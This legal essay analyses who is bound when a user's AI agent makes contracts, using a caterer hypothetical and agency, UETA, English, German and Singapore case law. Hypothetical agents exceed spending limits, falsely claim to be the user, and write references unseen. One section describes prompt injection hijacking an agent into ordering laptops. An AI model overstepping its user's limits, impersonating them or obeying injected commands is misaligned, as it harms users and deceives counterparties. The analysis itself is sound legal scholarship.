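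Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, describes a more awkward case, which the owner of a small UK business reported on social media. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it, until it produced a coupon code for 80% off. The customer then paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds, which the owner cancelled, refunding the deposit. Hinojosa argues that a shop should stand behind what its official chatbot promises, because customers can't tell which promises are authorized, and that boilerplate disclaimers should not change this. The argument is convincing for a customer who asks about a discount and gets an answer, but much less so for one who spends an hour pushing the chatbot for a bigger one, since the effort suggests that the shop hadn't meant to offer such a price.

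### Whether a tool needs apparent authority

These cases concern human agents. The wording of § 2.03 is a little wider than the definition of agency, because it covers apparent authority held by "an agent or other actor". Someone can therefore have apparent authority without legally being an agent. But § 3.05 refers to empowering a "person", so "other actor" probably doesn't include software.

DeMott would still use apparent authority by analogy. According to Mik, she suggests that the doctrine could supply "anchor points for liability" when someone holds out a tool that is not a person in dealings with outsiders. A business or user could not then escape liability by proving that the software had exceeded its instructions, which outsiders have no way to know.

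Mik commends the aim but thinks the doctrine may be redundant, because a tool's user is liable anyway. She is right about the caterer's $2,600 claim, since the caterer wouldn't recover any more by also proving that Maya made the software look authorized.

Apparent authority helps Maya more than the caterer because it has limits that attribution lacks. The third party must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and that belief must come from something the principal did. A caterer could not meet these requirements if she knew about the $2,000 cap or accepted $26,000 for sandwiches. Under attribution, Maya would need the law of mistake to get the same result. But these limits protect her only if a court applies apparent authority instead of attribution, because a caterer who could choose between them would choose attribution.

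A court has some room to enforce the limits under section 9(b) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which leaves the effect of an attributed message to "the context and surrounding circumstances" and to other law. The case for enforcing them is strongest when the message is signed "Maya's AI assistant", because the caterer can see that something other than Maya is writing. It is weaker when the message is signed "Maya", partly because, as Mik also objects, apparent authority presupposes that the third party perceives two actors. If the software hides its user entirely, the caterer has no appearance of authority to rely on, though the English case of *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893) controversially held an undisclosed principal liable even without one.

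### Approving the deal afterwards

The caterer can also win if Maya has ratified the deal. Section 4.01 of the Restatement, quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*, defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". Under § 4.02, ratification generally takes effect from the date of the original deal.

Maya can ratify by telling the caterer to go ahead, or by conduct that reasonably suggests consent. If she knows the price is $2,600 and lets the caterer serve the food, she has very probably ratified. Frankfurt Kurnit likewise describes ratification as knowingly accepting the benefits of an unauthorized act. Silence is less certain evidence of consent. It counts when a person who objected would be expected to speak up, so a week of silence after reading the caterer's confirmation looks like consent, but an afternoon's delay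 does not.

Section 4.06 protects a principal who approves without knowing the material facts. Suppose the software reports only "Caterer booked for Saturday!" and Maya pays a $500 deposit, thinking the total is within her limit. She hasn't ratified the $2,600 price. If she had the full email thread open and chose not to read it, a court could find that she accepted the risk of not knowing. But it should not treat her as knowing the price merely because the software had that information. Otherwise the software would supply both the unauthorized promise and the knowledge needed to approve it, and § 4.06 would protect hardly anyone who used an AI agent.

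For a similar reason, the software's own approval can't be ratification, which has to come from the principal or from someone the principal has authorized to give it. If the caterer asks, "Is Maya definitely fine with this?" and the software replies "Yes", no one else has approved anything. In *PT Satria*, the directors who had made the sale tried to ratify it at a board meeting, and the Privy Council held the meeting invalid because they hadn't disclosed what they stood to gain. Software can't ratify its own act even if it has no such personal interest.

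The remaining rules limit Maya's choice. She must have the legal capacity to ratify (§ 4.04), and she must accept the whole transaction (§ 4.07), so she can't keep the menu and cut the bill to $2,000. Under § 4.05, she also can't ratify if the caterer has already withdrawn, or if circumstances have already changed so much that holding the caterer to the deal would be unfair. These rules keep a principal from waiting to see whether an unauthorized bargain turns out well.

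Section 4.03 also requires the person who acted to have been acting, or claiming to act, as an agent. The Ninth Circuit held that defendants couldn't ratify an unauthorized advertising text because the company that sent it was neither their agent nor claiming to be. "Maya's AI assistant" does claim to act for her. Even if a court held that a program can't be "another" within § 4.01, the result would often be the same, because Maya would make a contract of her own by telling the caterer to go ahead. That contract would take effect only from then, rather than from when the assistant acted.

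### When an outsider has misled the software

An AI agent may also exceed its limit because somebody tricked it. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, and an outsider can plant a command in a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow it. The agent may then send a message that looks to the recipient like any other.

If the caterer planted the command, she can't hold Maya to the contract. She knows why the software agreed, so she can't reasonably believe it had authority, and fraud law would probably let Maya cancel anyway. The same should apply if someone else planted the command and the caterer learned of it before she accepted.

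Deciding who should bear the loss is harder when a stranger planted the command and the caterer is innocent. Apparent authority depends on what the caterer could see, and a normal booking at a normal price looks the same whether the software misjudged the budget or followed a hidden instruction. Kidd likewise won without having to show why Fuller had left out the condition. If the planted text only led Maya's software to choose a more expensive menu, the caterer's case is about as strong as before.

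But suppose a stranger takes control of the software, using a hidden command to make it order twenty laptops for delivery to an address Maya has never heard of. Hand doubted that a principal should be liable for an agent's total departure from the job. This order is more like a forged letter on stolen letterhead than a bad bargain by an assistant, and a forged letter does not normally bind the person whose name is on it. The shop could still argue estoppel if Maya had carelessly made the fraud possible, for instance by leaving the software unsupervised after a similar trick had worked on it. But using the software in the ordinary way, despite a general warning somewhere in its help pages, does not seem careless toward a shop she never meant to deal with.

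English banking law suggests when the recipient of an agent's instruction should stop and check. According to Fountain Court Chambers (2026), a bank carries out a clear payment instruction from an agent with apparent authority unless it has reasonable grounds for believing that the instruction is an attempt to defraud the customer. It must then hold back and verify the instruction. That rule was made for dishonest agents, and deceived software isn't trying to defraud anyone, but a supplier could look for similar signs. If an order is unlike anything the customer has bought before and gives a new delivery address in another city, the shop should telephone the customer before it ships the laptops.

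## When the third party thinks it is dealing with the user in person

Apparent authority protects a third party's reasonable belief about an agent's authority, so the third party must notice, or at least assume, that there is an agent as well as a principal. A caterer who gets an email signed "Maya" and doesn't know that Maya's assistant wrote it has no belief about what the assistant may agree to. Mik raises this problem against DeMott's suggestion that apparent authority could apply to software. She doubts that people see software as an agent separate from its principal. If Amazon used AI agents as shopping bots, she thinks hardly anyone would distinguish between Amazon and its bot. She thinks the doctrine would be even harder to apply if the software ran invisibly in the background or if two AI agents were dealing with each other.

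The usual statements of the rule support her. The Ninth Circuit's *4.6 Apparent Agency* requires a party to prove that the alleged principal caused it to believe a particular, named actor was the principal's agent. The caterer never noticed the software, so she can't claim she believed it was anyone's agent.

### Replies to Mik

Mik's Amazon example may be the weakest part of her argument. A company can act only through people or machines, so anyone who deals with Amazon knows that someone or something is acting for it, even if they never think about it. This makes it easier to accept Hinojosa's view that the existing doctrine of apparent authority covers a shop's chatbot without making the chatbot a legal person. But Maya can type her own emails, and a caterer who receives one will assume that she did. So the objection is stronger for private users than for companies.

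DeMott could answer that the caterer believes more than the doctrine requires. The caterer thinks Maya herself read the price and agreed to it, and it would be strange to protect a caterer who knew about the assistant but not one who was misled further. This is a good argument about fairness, but some of the doctrine's limits work only if the third party knows an agent is involved. If "Maya's AI assistant" agrees to pay $26,000 for a small lunch, the caterer should ask whether the assistant has authority to do that. When the same message comes from "Maya", nobody's authority seems to be in question, because Maya may spend her money as she likes, and the caterer can only wonder whether she made a mistake.

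Estoppel fits better. Under § 2.05 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the third party must have believed that the transaction was "on the person's account". The caterer did, and she turned away other work because of it. It is harder to tie her belief to something Maya did or failed to do. A court could say that Maya intended sellers to take the emails as hers, even though she never intended this price. But the word "actor" may exclude software here, as it probably does in § 2.03.

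Banks faced a similar problem with electronic payments, and American legislatures solved it largely without agency law. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states have adopted, governs wire transfers. In the official comment, which the South Carolina Legislature publishes with its version, the drafters write that common-law concepts of an agent's authority "are not helpful" when a bank must act on a message on a screen and can't tell who sent it. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the order passes it, the order generally counts as the customer's, even if a fraudster sent it. Under Illinois's version, *810 ILCS 5/4A-202*, a customer who refuses the bank's reasonable procedure and chooses another can agree in writing to be bound by orders "whether or not authorized".

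Maya and her caterer have no such agreement. Her password protects her mailbox, but she never promised the caterer that every message sent from it would bind her.

### Signing another person's name

Courts had to decide the legal effect of writing someone else's name long before software could do it. In 1940, the London County Council let a property in Hammersmith to a company called Vitamins Limited. The council could end the tenancy with a notice "signed by the Valuer to the Council". In 1954, it wanted the land for a road and sent notices to Vitamins Limited and to an associated company next door. Assistants had written the name of the valuer, J. E. J. Toole, on both notices, and the handwriting differed. The tenants argued that the notices were invalid. If they were right, a new statute would make it much harder for the council to remove them.

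In *London County Council v Agricultural Food Products Ltd* (1955), Lord Justice Denning said in the Court of Appeal that the assistants who signed Toole's name should have added "p.p." to show that they were signing for him. He called the omission "bad practice because it is misleading" and, without precedent, would have considered the signature invalid. But judges had upheld similar signatures in 1873 and 1891, so he thought this one was valid as long as Toole had authorized it.

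On this reasoning, an email signed "Maya" that accepts a price of $1,900 can bind her even though she didn't write it and the caterer didn't know that. The case helps the caterer much less if the email accepts $2,600, because the signature binds Maya only if she authorized it.

In the English case *Ramsay v Love*, the chef Gordon Ramsay disputed a guarantee that his father-in-law, Christopher Hutcheson, had signed in Ramsay's name with a signature-writing machine. Hutcheson ran Ramsay's company. According to Osborne Clarke's *An agents authority extends to signing documents with an automated signature machine* (2015), the judge found that Hutcheson had acted within his authority, so the guarantee bound Ramsay. Both sides accepted that a guarantor doesn't have to hold the pen, and the judge did not rule on whether machine signatures are valid. The dispute was about the man who decided to use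 the machine, whereas Maya's software chose the terms as well as signing them.

American courts have a separate rule for a helper who only does the writing, whom they call an amanuensis. They treat the signature as that of the person who told the helper to sign. In the Supreme Court of California's *Estate of Stephens* (2002), Austin Stephens, who was blind, had told his daughter Shirley to sign his name on a deed that made her a joint owner of his house. An agent needs written authority to sign a deed in California, and Shirley's power of attorney did not let her give his property to herself. The court upheld the deed because she had exercised no judgment or discretion and had acted as a "mere" amanuensis. It added that if the helper benefits from the document, a court must presume the signature invalid until the helper proves that the signing was mechanical. In this case, the evidence that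 Austin wanted the transfer was overwhelming.

Judges also call an amanuensis an instrument, but they use the word more narrowly than the Restatement does for computer programs. Shirley was her father's instrument only because she made no decisions. If she had chosen the terms, the ordinary rules on agents would have applied, including the need for written authority. By that standard, software is like an amanuensis when it sends an email Maya has approved, but not when it negotiates a price.

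The comparison is imperfect because a person who stops being an amanuensis can still be an agent, while software may have no other legal status. Maya could still use it to argue that not everything her software writes should be treated as if she had dictated it. The comparison may also give courts a reason to examine deals more closely when the software's provider earns a commission from the seller, though the provider, unlike Shirley, is not a party to the deal.

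### Whose act an electronic signature is

Under § 9 of UETA, which Massachusetts enacted as *Attribution of electronic signature; effect*, an electronic signature counts as a person's own if making it was that person's act. A party can prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure identifies the signer.

The drafters' comment describes three ways a name might get onto an emailed order: the buyer types it, the buyer's employee types it "pursuant to authority", or the buyer's computer adds it to an order it issues after receiving inventory information "within particular parameters". The signature is the buyer's in each case. Maya's software resembles the computer in the third case, and the drafters say that a person's acts include those of the person's electronic agent.

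However, the drafters did not give an example in which the employee lacked authority or the computer ignored its parameters. They also wrote that § 9 does not change the existing rules of attribution and that other law would give the same result if their examples had taken place on paper. If a human assistant had signed "Maya" on a paper order for $2,600, against instructions, Maya could have denied that the signature was hers unless apparent authority, estoppel or ratification applied. Her lawyer could argue that the same should be true of an order sent by email. The caterer's lawyer would reply that the drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and that whether a tool had permission is irrelevant. That reply is closer to the comment's language, but the system in the drafters' example did what its owner had programmed it to do.

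Security procedures help less in this dispute than in one about a suspected hacker. If Maya has a strong password and confirms each new login on her phone, that is good evidence that the email came from her or from something she let into the account, but it doesn't show which. The provider's logs might show this if they record when the software wrote the message and whether Maya opened it before it was sent. The caterer has only the email, so she would probably need Maya or the provider to produce those logs.

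The name at the end of the email is not conclusive either. The drafters note that courts have reached different answers on whether a letterhead on a fax counts as a signature, depending on whether the sender meant it to authenticate the document. In *Goodman v Eban (J) Ltd*, a 1954 English case about a solicitor's rubber stamp, Sir Raymond Evershed said that the signer must add the name so as to "personally authenticate the document". Maya may have intended her software to sign emails in her name, but she did not personally authenticate one that she never saw.

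### The German eBay case

German law calls what Maya's software did *Handeln unter fremdem Namen*, or acting under another's name. Lena Kunz, who teaches law at Heidelberg, contrasts it with acting *in* another's name, where an ordinary agent makes clear who the principal is. In *Vertragliche Haftung für unbefugte Nutzung eines eBay-Mitgliedskontos* (2011, VIII ZR 289/09), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) applied the concept of acting under another's name to an online account.

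In March 2008, someone used a woman's password-protected eBay account to offer the complete furnishings of a bar, with a starting bid of €1. A man bid up to €1,000. The listing disappeared the next day, while he was the highest bidder, and he sued the woman for €32,820, the difference between his bid and what he said the goods were worth. She denied having listed them. The courts assumed that her fiancé had done so while she was away. He had come across her login details by chance, and she knew nothing about the sale.

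The listing included the fiancé's email address and mobile number, but the judges thought a bidder would take these as contact details and still regard the account holder as the seller. They applied the rules on agency by analogy, even though the fiancé had not meant to act as her agent. Under those rules, the sale would have bound her if she had authorized it beforehand or approved it afterwards. It would also have bound her under what German lawyers call authority by toleration, if she had knowingly let him act for her and the bidder could reasonably take this as permission.

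The last possibility was authority by appearance. The bidder would have had to show that the account holder could have discovered and stopped the sale by taking proper care, and that he was entitled to assume she knew of it and approved. Usually, the person using the account must also have done so repeatedly or for some time. The bidder lost, since her fiancé had used the account only once and the judges saw no reason why she should have expected it.

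The bidder had also argued that the account holder was liable because she had not kept her password safe. Two years earlier, another panel of the court had accepted a similar argument when someone used a spouse's eBay account to infringe intellectual property rights. The judges refused to extend it to contracts, because German agency law puts the risk of missing authority on the third party, and carelessness alone doesn't shift that risk. They thought online security in 2008 and 2011 was too weak for a bidder to be sure that only the registered member was using an account. Login security has improved since then, but people also let software use their accounts, so a familiar account name may still be poor evidence of who is writing.

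eBay's terms made members liable for all activity on their accounts, but this did not help the bidder either. He was not a party to the contract between eBay and the woman. If the clause had been meant to protect bidders, the judges would have struck it down, because it would have imposed unlimited liability even on members who could not have prevented the misuse. A provider's terms that make Maya responsible for everything its software does would face the same objection in Germany if her caterer tried to rely on them.

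The analogy with agency already gives a good answer to Mik. Although the bidder thought he was dealing with one person, the judges could use agency rules by looking at what that person had done to give others that impression. Matthias Schneider, who has written a book on account misuse, would prefer a separate rule on when people may rely on the appearance an account creates.

### An account opened to software on purpose

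Unlike the woman in the eBay case, who had not given anyone access to her account, Maya connected her mailbox so that her software could write to sellers. If the software had accepted a price within her $2,000 limit, she would be bound under the German approach because she had authorized it. A German judge would have to extend the analogy from a fiancé to a program, but that is a small step if the judge mainly considers the account holder's conduct.

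At $2,600, it matters what Maya knew. If she knew her software had already closed several deals by email and let it continue, a court could find that she tolerated this use of her name. If the software had never booked anything before, there would be no pattern of use, and the eBay judgment would favor her.

Requiring a pattern makes sense when someone gets into an account by chance, because the holder has no reason to expect it. It makes less sense when a user deliberately lets software write to strangers under her name, so a court could fairly require Maya's caterer to show less of a pattern. The court should still consider why Maya gave the software access to her account. If she had connected her mailbox only so that the software could sort newsletters, an email to a caterer would be nearly as unexpected as the bar furniture.

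This seems to be the best way to handle an email signed "Maya", because it protects the caterer without ignoring what Maya allowed. American judges could reach much the same result through estoppel, or by considering the surrounding circumstances, as UETA requires. At present, though, they would find it easier to treat the email as Maya's own, and the caterer would then win without having to show any pattern.

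### When hiding the software is a legal wrong

Maya's software let the caterer believe that Maya was writing. Rida notes that the grounds for challenging consent, including fraud, still apply when software makes a contract, so the ordinary American rules on misrepresentation matter here. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts defines a misrepresentation as an assertion that doesn't match the facts. The other side can cancel the contract if the assertion was fraudulent or material and they justifiably relied on it when they agreed. Silence counts as an assertion only in limited cases, such as when a person knows that speaking up would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and good faith requires them to speak.

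By signing the email "Maya", the software does slightly more than stay silent about its role. It implies that Maya stands behind the order, which is true if she authorized it. It also implies that she wrote the email, which is false but rarely matters in an ordinary purchase, because the caterer mostly needs to know who will pay and where to bring the food. Denning made a similar point about the notices from the London County Council. The tenancy agreement referred to the valuer by his office, not his name, so "the personality of the Valuer" didn't matter.

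It would be different if the caterer asked, "Is this Maya herself?" and the software answered, "Yes, it's me." That answer is false, and it is probably material if the caterer would otherwise have phoned to confirm the price. If a court attributed the statement to Maya, it could let the caterer cancel even though she knew nothing about it, because a material misrepresentation doesn't have to be deliberate. A fraud claim would be harder, since it normally requires someone who knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. Maya would be much more exposed to liability if she had told the software to deny being software.

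The right to cancel is of little use to this caterer, who wants to keep the job. It would help a seller who regretted the deal, such as one who gave "Maya" a discount because the emails seemed personal. Some statutes also require software to identify itself, even if the other side has lost nothing.

In other dealings, the reader cares a great deal about whether the message really comes from the user. Suppose Maya's former nanny needs a reference, and the software tells another family that the nanny is patient and reliable, then signs "Maya". If Maya read the letter and agreed with it, it hardly matters who drafted it. If she never saw it, the recommendation reflects nobody's experience of the nanny, so the family has received a false statement about the very thing they wanted to know. If they hired the nanny because of it and suffered a loss, they could try a claim for negligent misrepresentation,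 as Moffatt did against Air Canada.

A student who submits exam answers written by software misleads the examiners about whose work they are grading, even if the student has read and agrees with every answer. Unless the rules allow such help, the student has cheated, and the university could refuse or withdraw the qualification.

The law offers less help to someone who learns that software wrote months of love letters signed by another person. They may feel badly deceived, but they usually have no contract to cancel and no financial loss to recover. A claim is more realistic if the letters persuaded them to send money.

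### Acts that only the person can do

Some acts have no legal effect when someone else performs them, even with clear permission. Under section 3.04(3) of the Restatement, an agent's performance of a non-delegable act does not count as the principal's. USLegal's examples are voting, making a will and testifying in court. German law has a similar exclusion, and Kunz's first condition for valid representation is that the transaction is not highly personal.

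A sworn statement belongs in this group because the person swearing it vouches for their own knowledge. UETA allows electronic notarization, but in the drafters' example the notary must still be in the room with the buyer, check the buyer's identity and take the oath. Many states have since allowed notaries to work over video, but the person must still appear. If Maya's software completed and submitted an affidavit in her name, she would not have sworn to anything.

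Often a person must make the decision personally but may have someone else do the writing. The Office of Legal Counsel (2005), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, concluded that a president may have a subordinate sign a bill by autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, but stressed that it was not suggesting the president could delegate the decision to approve the bill. Similarly, American statutes on wills often let another person write the testator's name in the testator's presence and at the testator's direction.

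Maya could therefore use software to type up a will she had decided on, if she followed the formalities for signing it. She could not have the software choose how to divide her property and sign for her. This limit is hard to explain if everything a tool does counts as its user's own act, because Maya would then have made that will herself, without delegating anything. Even lawyers who regard software as an instrument need a way to distinguish using it to carry out a decision from leaving the decision to it.

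## When the user stays hidden behind the software

When the user is hidden, the caterer gets an email from "Alex" and has never heard of Maya. If Alex were a human assistant, fairly settled common-law rules would govern the deal, because merchants have long traded through people who did not say whom they worked for.

### Undisclosed and unidentified principals

Under § 6.01 of the Restatement, an agent who names its principal normally doesn't become a party to the contract. If Alex mentions a client without naming Maya, she is an unidentified principal, and § 6.02 makes both her and Alex parties unless Alex and the caterer agree to leave Alex out. Desai and Riedl quote the drafters' explanation that a seller who can't check the client's "reputation, assets, and other indicia of creditworthiness" is unlikely to rely on the client alone.

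If Alex doesn't mention a client, Maya is an undisclosed principal, and § 6.03 applies. Alex is again a party to the contract. Maya is also a party if Alex had actual authority and the contract doesn't exclude her. Apparent authority can bind an unidentified principal but is not enough under § 6.03.

The doctrine lets Maya be a party to a contract with someone who has never heard of her. LawTeacher's *Theoretical Justification* (2018) quotes Lord Lloyd, who admitted that the doctrine "runs counter to fundamental principles of privity of contract", the rule that only the parties to a contract can sue or be sued on it, but thought "commercial convenience" justified it.

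The passage comes from *Siu Yin Kwan v. Eastern Insurance*, which the Privy Council decided in December 1993. Ten years earlier, the sailing ship Osprey had dragged its moorings in Repulse Bay, Hong Kong, during a typhoon and sunk, killing eight of its nine crew. According to the South China Morning Post's *Osprey case decision by Law Lords*, the families of two crewmen each won HK$242,000 in compensation from the ship's owner, Axelson, and then tried to claim it from the insurer. But the policy did not name Axelson. As Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Siu Yin Kwan and another v. Eastern Insurance Co. Ltd* records, the party it named as the insured had signed the proposal form without saying it was acting as an agent. The Hong Kong courts rejected the families' claim, but the Privy Council allowed it because the policy covered Axelson as the undisclosed principal.

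Under the rules as Lord Lloyd summarized them, an undisclosed principal may sue and be sued on a contract an agent made within its actual authority, provided the agent meant to act for the principal. The agent may also sue and be sued. Any defense the third party has against the agent can also be used against the principal. So if a human Alex already owed the caterer $300 for an earlier lunch, and Maya sued the caterer for failing to turn up, the caterer could generally set the $300 against Maya's claim. The terms of the contract or the surrounding circumstances may exclude the principal by showing that the agent is the only party on its side of the contract.

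Estates Gazette's *Secured Residential Funding plc v Nationwide Building Society* describes an English lender that later benefited from these rules. The lender had advanced £270,000 on a property that sold for only £150,000 after the borrowers defaulted, and it wanted to sue over the valuation. Someone else had ordered the valuation, but the judge let the lender sue as that person's undisclosed principal.

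### Sellers who would have refused

Some buyers hide because they expect the seller to turn them away. The president of Kelly Asphalt suspected that a competitor, Barber Asphalt, might not quote his company a price, so Kelly had a man named Booth order paving blocks under Booth's own name. The blocks were unmerchantable, and Kelly sued. Barber argued that it would never have sold to Kelly and so had never agreed to the contract.

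Cardozo (1914) rejected this defense in *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co*, writing for New York's highest court. Barber had meant to contract with Booth and had done so, and it had got whatever it expected from Booth's "character and substance". Kelly's private suspicion could not undo an otherwise complete contract. Cardozo also stressed that Barber had never refused to deal with Kelly, and that Booth had not lied, because nobody had asked him anything.

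English judges have reached different results depending on what was for sale. In *Said v. Butt* (1920), a London theater refused to sell a first-night ticket to a man who had quarreled with it. He had a friend buy one, and the managing director, Butt, turned him away at the door. The judge held that the theater had no contract with him, because a first night is a special occasion for which a theater may choose its audience. In *Dyster v. Randall* (1926), a man who knew that a company would not sell him building land had a friend buy it in the friend's name. The judge enforced the sale because it did not depend on the buyer's personal qualities and the friend had not lied about whom he was buying for.

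Many lawyers doubt *Said*, because the theater had sold the friend a ticket and was willing to admit the friend. The two English cases are still consistent if a hidden buyer may use a go-between for an ordinary purchase but not for one in which the seller is choosing a particular person to deal with.

Suppose Maya failed to pay this caterer last year, and the caterer wrote that she would never work for Maya again. Maya then has her software book the caterer under the name "Alex". Catering a lunch is closer to selling land than to choosing an audience, since most caterers will feed anyone who pays. But this caterer remembers an unpaid bill and is worried about being paid. If Alex were a real person, Cardozo would answer that the caterer wanted Alex's promise to pay and has it. If Alex is software, the caterer has only Maya's promise, which she had already decided not to accept.

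Section 6.11(4) of the Restatement deals with agents who lie about having a principal. The caterer may cancel if she can show that Alex falsely said it wasn't acting for anyone, and that either Alex or Maya had notice that the caterer would not have dealt with Maya. For example, the caterer might ask, "Is this party for you?" and Alex might answer, "Yes, it's my birthday." If Maya had read the caterer's angry letter, the caterer can cancel. It shouldn't matter whether Alex ever found the letter in Maya's inbox, because Maya's own notice is enough. If Maya and the caterer have no history, § 6.11(4) doesn't let the caterer cancel, although the general rules on misrepresentation might if the lie was important to her decision.

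The software could also falsely claim to be human, but § 6.11(4) concerns whom Alex is working for. An email that says "I'm a real person, and I'm booking for a client" is false, but it discloses that Alex has a principal.

### Purchases the hidden owner had forbidden

All of this assumes that the agent stayed within its instructions. *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1893) is the famous English case about a hidden principal whose agent did not. A man named Humble had transferred his beerhouse business to a firm of brewers, who kept him on as manager. His name stayed on the license and over the door. The brewers let him buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and supplied everything else themselves. Over some years, Humble also bought cigars and Bovril, a beef extract, from Watteau, who had never heard of the brewers and gave credit to Humble alone. When Watteau learned who owned the business, he sued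 the brewers.

The brewers had to pay £22 12s 6d. The court reasoned that a person found to be the real principal is liable for everything an agent of that kind usually has authority to do, even if the principal had privately forbidden it. Otherwise, a hidden owner could always defeat a supplier's claim by producing a secret limit on the agent's authority. The judges compared the brewers to a sleeping partner, who is liable for the ordinary dealings of the partner whom customers see.

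Critics answer that none of the usual reasons for holding a principal liable applied. Humble had no actual authority to buy cigars, and he had no apparent authority because Watteau didn't know there was a principal and so couldn't have believed anyone had authorized him. Watteau had relied on Humble's credit and was lucky to find a richer defendant to sue. In 1984 the English judge Bingham said he would be wary of following the decision, and in 1990 British Columbia's Court of Appeal refused to follow it.

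The best defense of the decision is economic. Rasmusen (2004), who compares the problem to accident law, argues that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it most easily, and uses this efficiency argument to explain the rules on undisclosed principals. The brewers chose Humble, left his name over the door and could have checked what he was buying. Watteau would have had to ask Humble who owned the shop before selling him cigars. This is a good reason to put the loss on the brewers when Humble can't pay, but it doesn't explain why Watteau should have a claim against the brewers when Humble can pay.

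The American Law Institute has replaced the broad English principle with a two-part rule, § 2.06. First, an undisclosed principal is liable to a third party who has justifiably changed position to its detriment. This applies if the principal has notice of what the agent is doing and that it might lead others to change their positions, but takes no reasonable steps to tell them the facts. Second, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on instructions that cut the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have assumed "if the principal had been disclosed".

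This is narrower than *Watteau* because a court has to imagine a particular third party who knows about the principal and ask what they could reasonably have believed. The brewers might well have lost anyway, because a supplier who knew that they owned the Victoria Hotel might have guessed that they provided the beer, but would have had less reason to think that the manager couldn't buy cigars.

Section 2.06 gives a sensible answer to the $2,600 email, if a court is willing to apply it to software by analogy. If the caterer had known that Alex was booking for someone called Maya, she would still have had no reason to suspect a limit of $2,000, because people commonly let an assistant hiring a caterer agree to a normal price. Maya would therefore probably be bound. She would not be bound if the price were $26,000 for a small lunch, because nobody could reasonably assume that an assistant had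 authority to agree to that.

It is less clear whether the imagined caterer should also know that Alex is a program. If she does, her case becomes as uncertain as the one about "Maya's AI assistant". But § 2.06 changes only one fact, the disclosure of the principal. It also seems fairer to let the imagined caterer believe Alex is human, because the actual caterer thought she was writing to a person, and Maya should not gain an argument from a second fact that her own software concealed.

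The other part of § 2.06 works much like ordinary estoppel. If the caterer says in a forwarded message that she has turned down another client, and Maya reads it and does nothing, Maya is probably liable even if a court refuses to treat software as having any authority.

### Why a hidden principal could not ratify

The facts of *Keighley, Maxsted & Co. v. Durant* (1901) are close to Maya's. A company authorized Roberts, a corn merchant, to buy wheat for himself and the company jointly, up to a certain price. Roberts agreed to a higher price and bought in his own name, though he intended the purchase for both of them. The seller, Durant, thought he was dealing only with Roberts. The company approved the purchase the next day. When neither Roberts nor the company took the wheat, Durant sued the company for his loss.

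The House of Lords held that the company was not liable. A person can ratify a contract only if whoever made it claimed to be acting for them, and Roberts had kept his intention to himself. The rule prevents strangers from stepping into other people's bargains. If private intentions were enough, a merchant who had made a profitable deal for himself could later say he had meant it for a friend, and nobody could easily disprove it.

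Under this rule, Maya couldn't ratify a $2,600 booking by "Alex". Suppose she learns the price and decides she likes the menu, but the caterer has found a better-paying client. Maya can't hold the caterer to the deal by approving it. She would have to make her own contract, which the caterer could refuse. If the lunch goes ahead with Maya's knowledge, she will owe the caterer either the price, if she agreed to it by her conduct, or a reasonable sum for the food she knowingly accepted.

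Unlike English law, the Restatement lets an undisclosed principal ratify, because § 4.03 requires only that someone *acted* as an agent, even without claiming to. The English worry about invented intentions is also weaker with AI agents, because the software's log normally records who asked for a caterer and when, whereas Roberts's intention was in his head. A log entry showing that Maya gave "Alex" the job on Monday would rebut a claim that she made up the instruction on Thursday.

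### There is no Alex to sue

The caterer in these examples can usually find some rule that makes Maya liable. But the common law tolerated hidden principals largely because the third party always had somebody else to sue. Watteau could sue Humble, Barber could sue Booth, and Durant could sue Roberts. Even if the principal was never identified, the seller still had the contract it had bargained for, with the person it had dealt with.

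"Alex" can't fill that position, because the caterer can't sue a program, whether on the contract or for breach of warranty of authority.

Other rules stop working as intended when there is no second party. For example, a caterer might state in her terms that she contracts only with the person named in the booking. If Alex, the agent named in the booking, is human, this would exclude any hidden client and still leave her with a contract with Alex. But if Alex is software and a court treats it as a go-between, she has excluded the only person who could pay her.

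Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a similar gap in a dispute over a food stall. Seah Boon Lock had signed the license for the stall, but it emerged at trial that he might not own the business there. The trial judge decided that Seah had acted for some undisclosed principal and that it didn't matter who. *Family Food Court (a firm) v Seah Boon Lock and Another* (Phang, 2008) rejected this "halfway house". Anyone who alleges a hidden principal must identify them, and if they can't, the court should treat the person who signed as acting for himself. That default is workable when a person signed, but if nobody can say who is behind "Alex", treating Alex as acting for itself would leave the court with a contract that has only one party.

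Desai and Riedl explain that making an agent liable for failing to name its principal also gives it a good reason to do so, and that the agent is in the best position to name the principal. A program isn't deterred by the threat of liability. On their account, the standard computer-science model of an agent doesn't cover whether outsiders know that a principal exists. But they think designers can require software to tell outsiders who its principal is and how far its authority extends, and that this could be more reliable than the fear of a lawsuit, which people often ignore. For example, a provider could refuse to let its software send a first email to a stranger without the user's name. EU law already requires something similar for advertising, where the recipient must be able to tell on whose behalf a message was sent.

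### Maya under a pseudonym

On the instrument view, Maya dealt with the caterer directly, writing to her through a program and signing with an invented name. People may generally do business under any name they like, as long as they don't use it to defraud anyone. The contract is therefore between the caterer and Maya.

The English case of *King's Norton Metal v. Edridge, Merrett* (1897) shows how this works even when the name is part of a fraud. A man called Wallis ordered wire by post as "Hallam & Co.", a firm that did not exist, on letterhead with a picture of a large factory. The Court of Appeal held that the sellers had made a contract with whoever wrote the letters, namely Wallis. They could have canceled the contract for fraud, but Wallis had already resold the wire to a buyer who knew nothing about the fraud, and that buyer could keep the wire.

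This explanation fits "Alex" better than the undisclosed principal doctrine does. A court wouldn't have to find that software intended to act for Maya, as Lord Lloyd's summary would require, or pretend that Alex was a party. A term limiting the contract to "the person named in the booking" would mean Maya. The caterer would also avoid any argument about authority.

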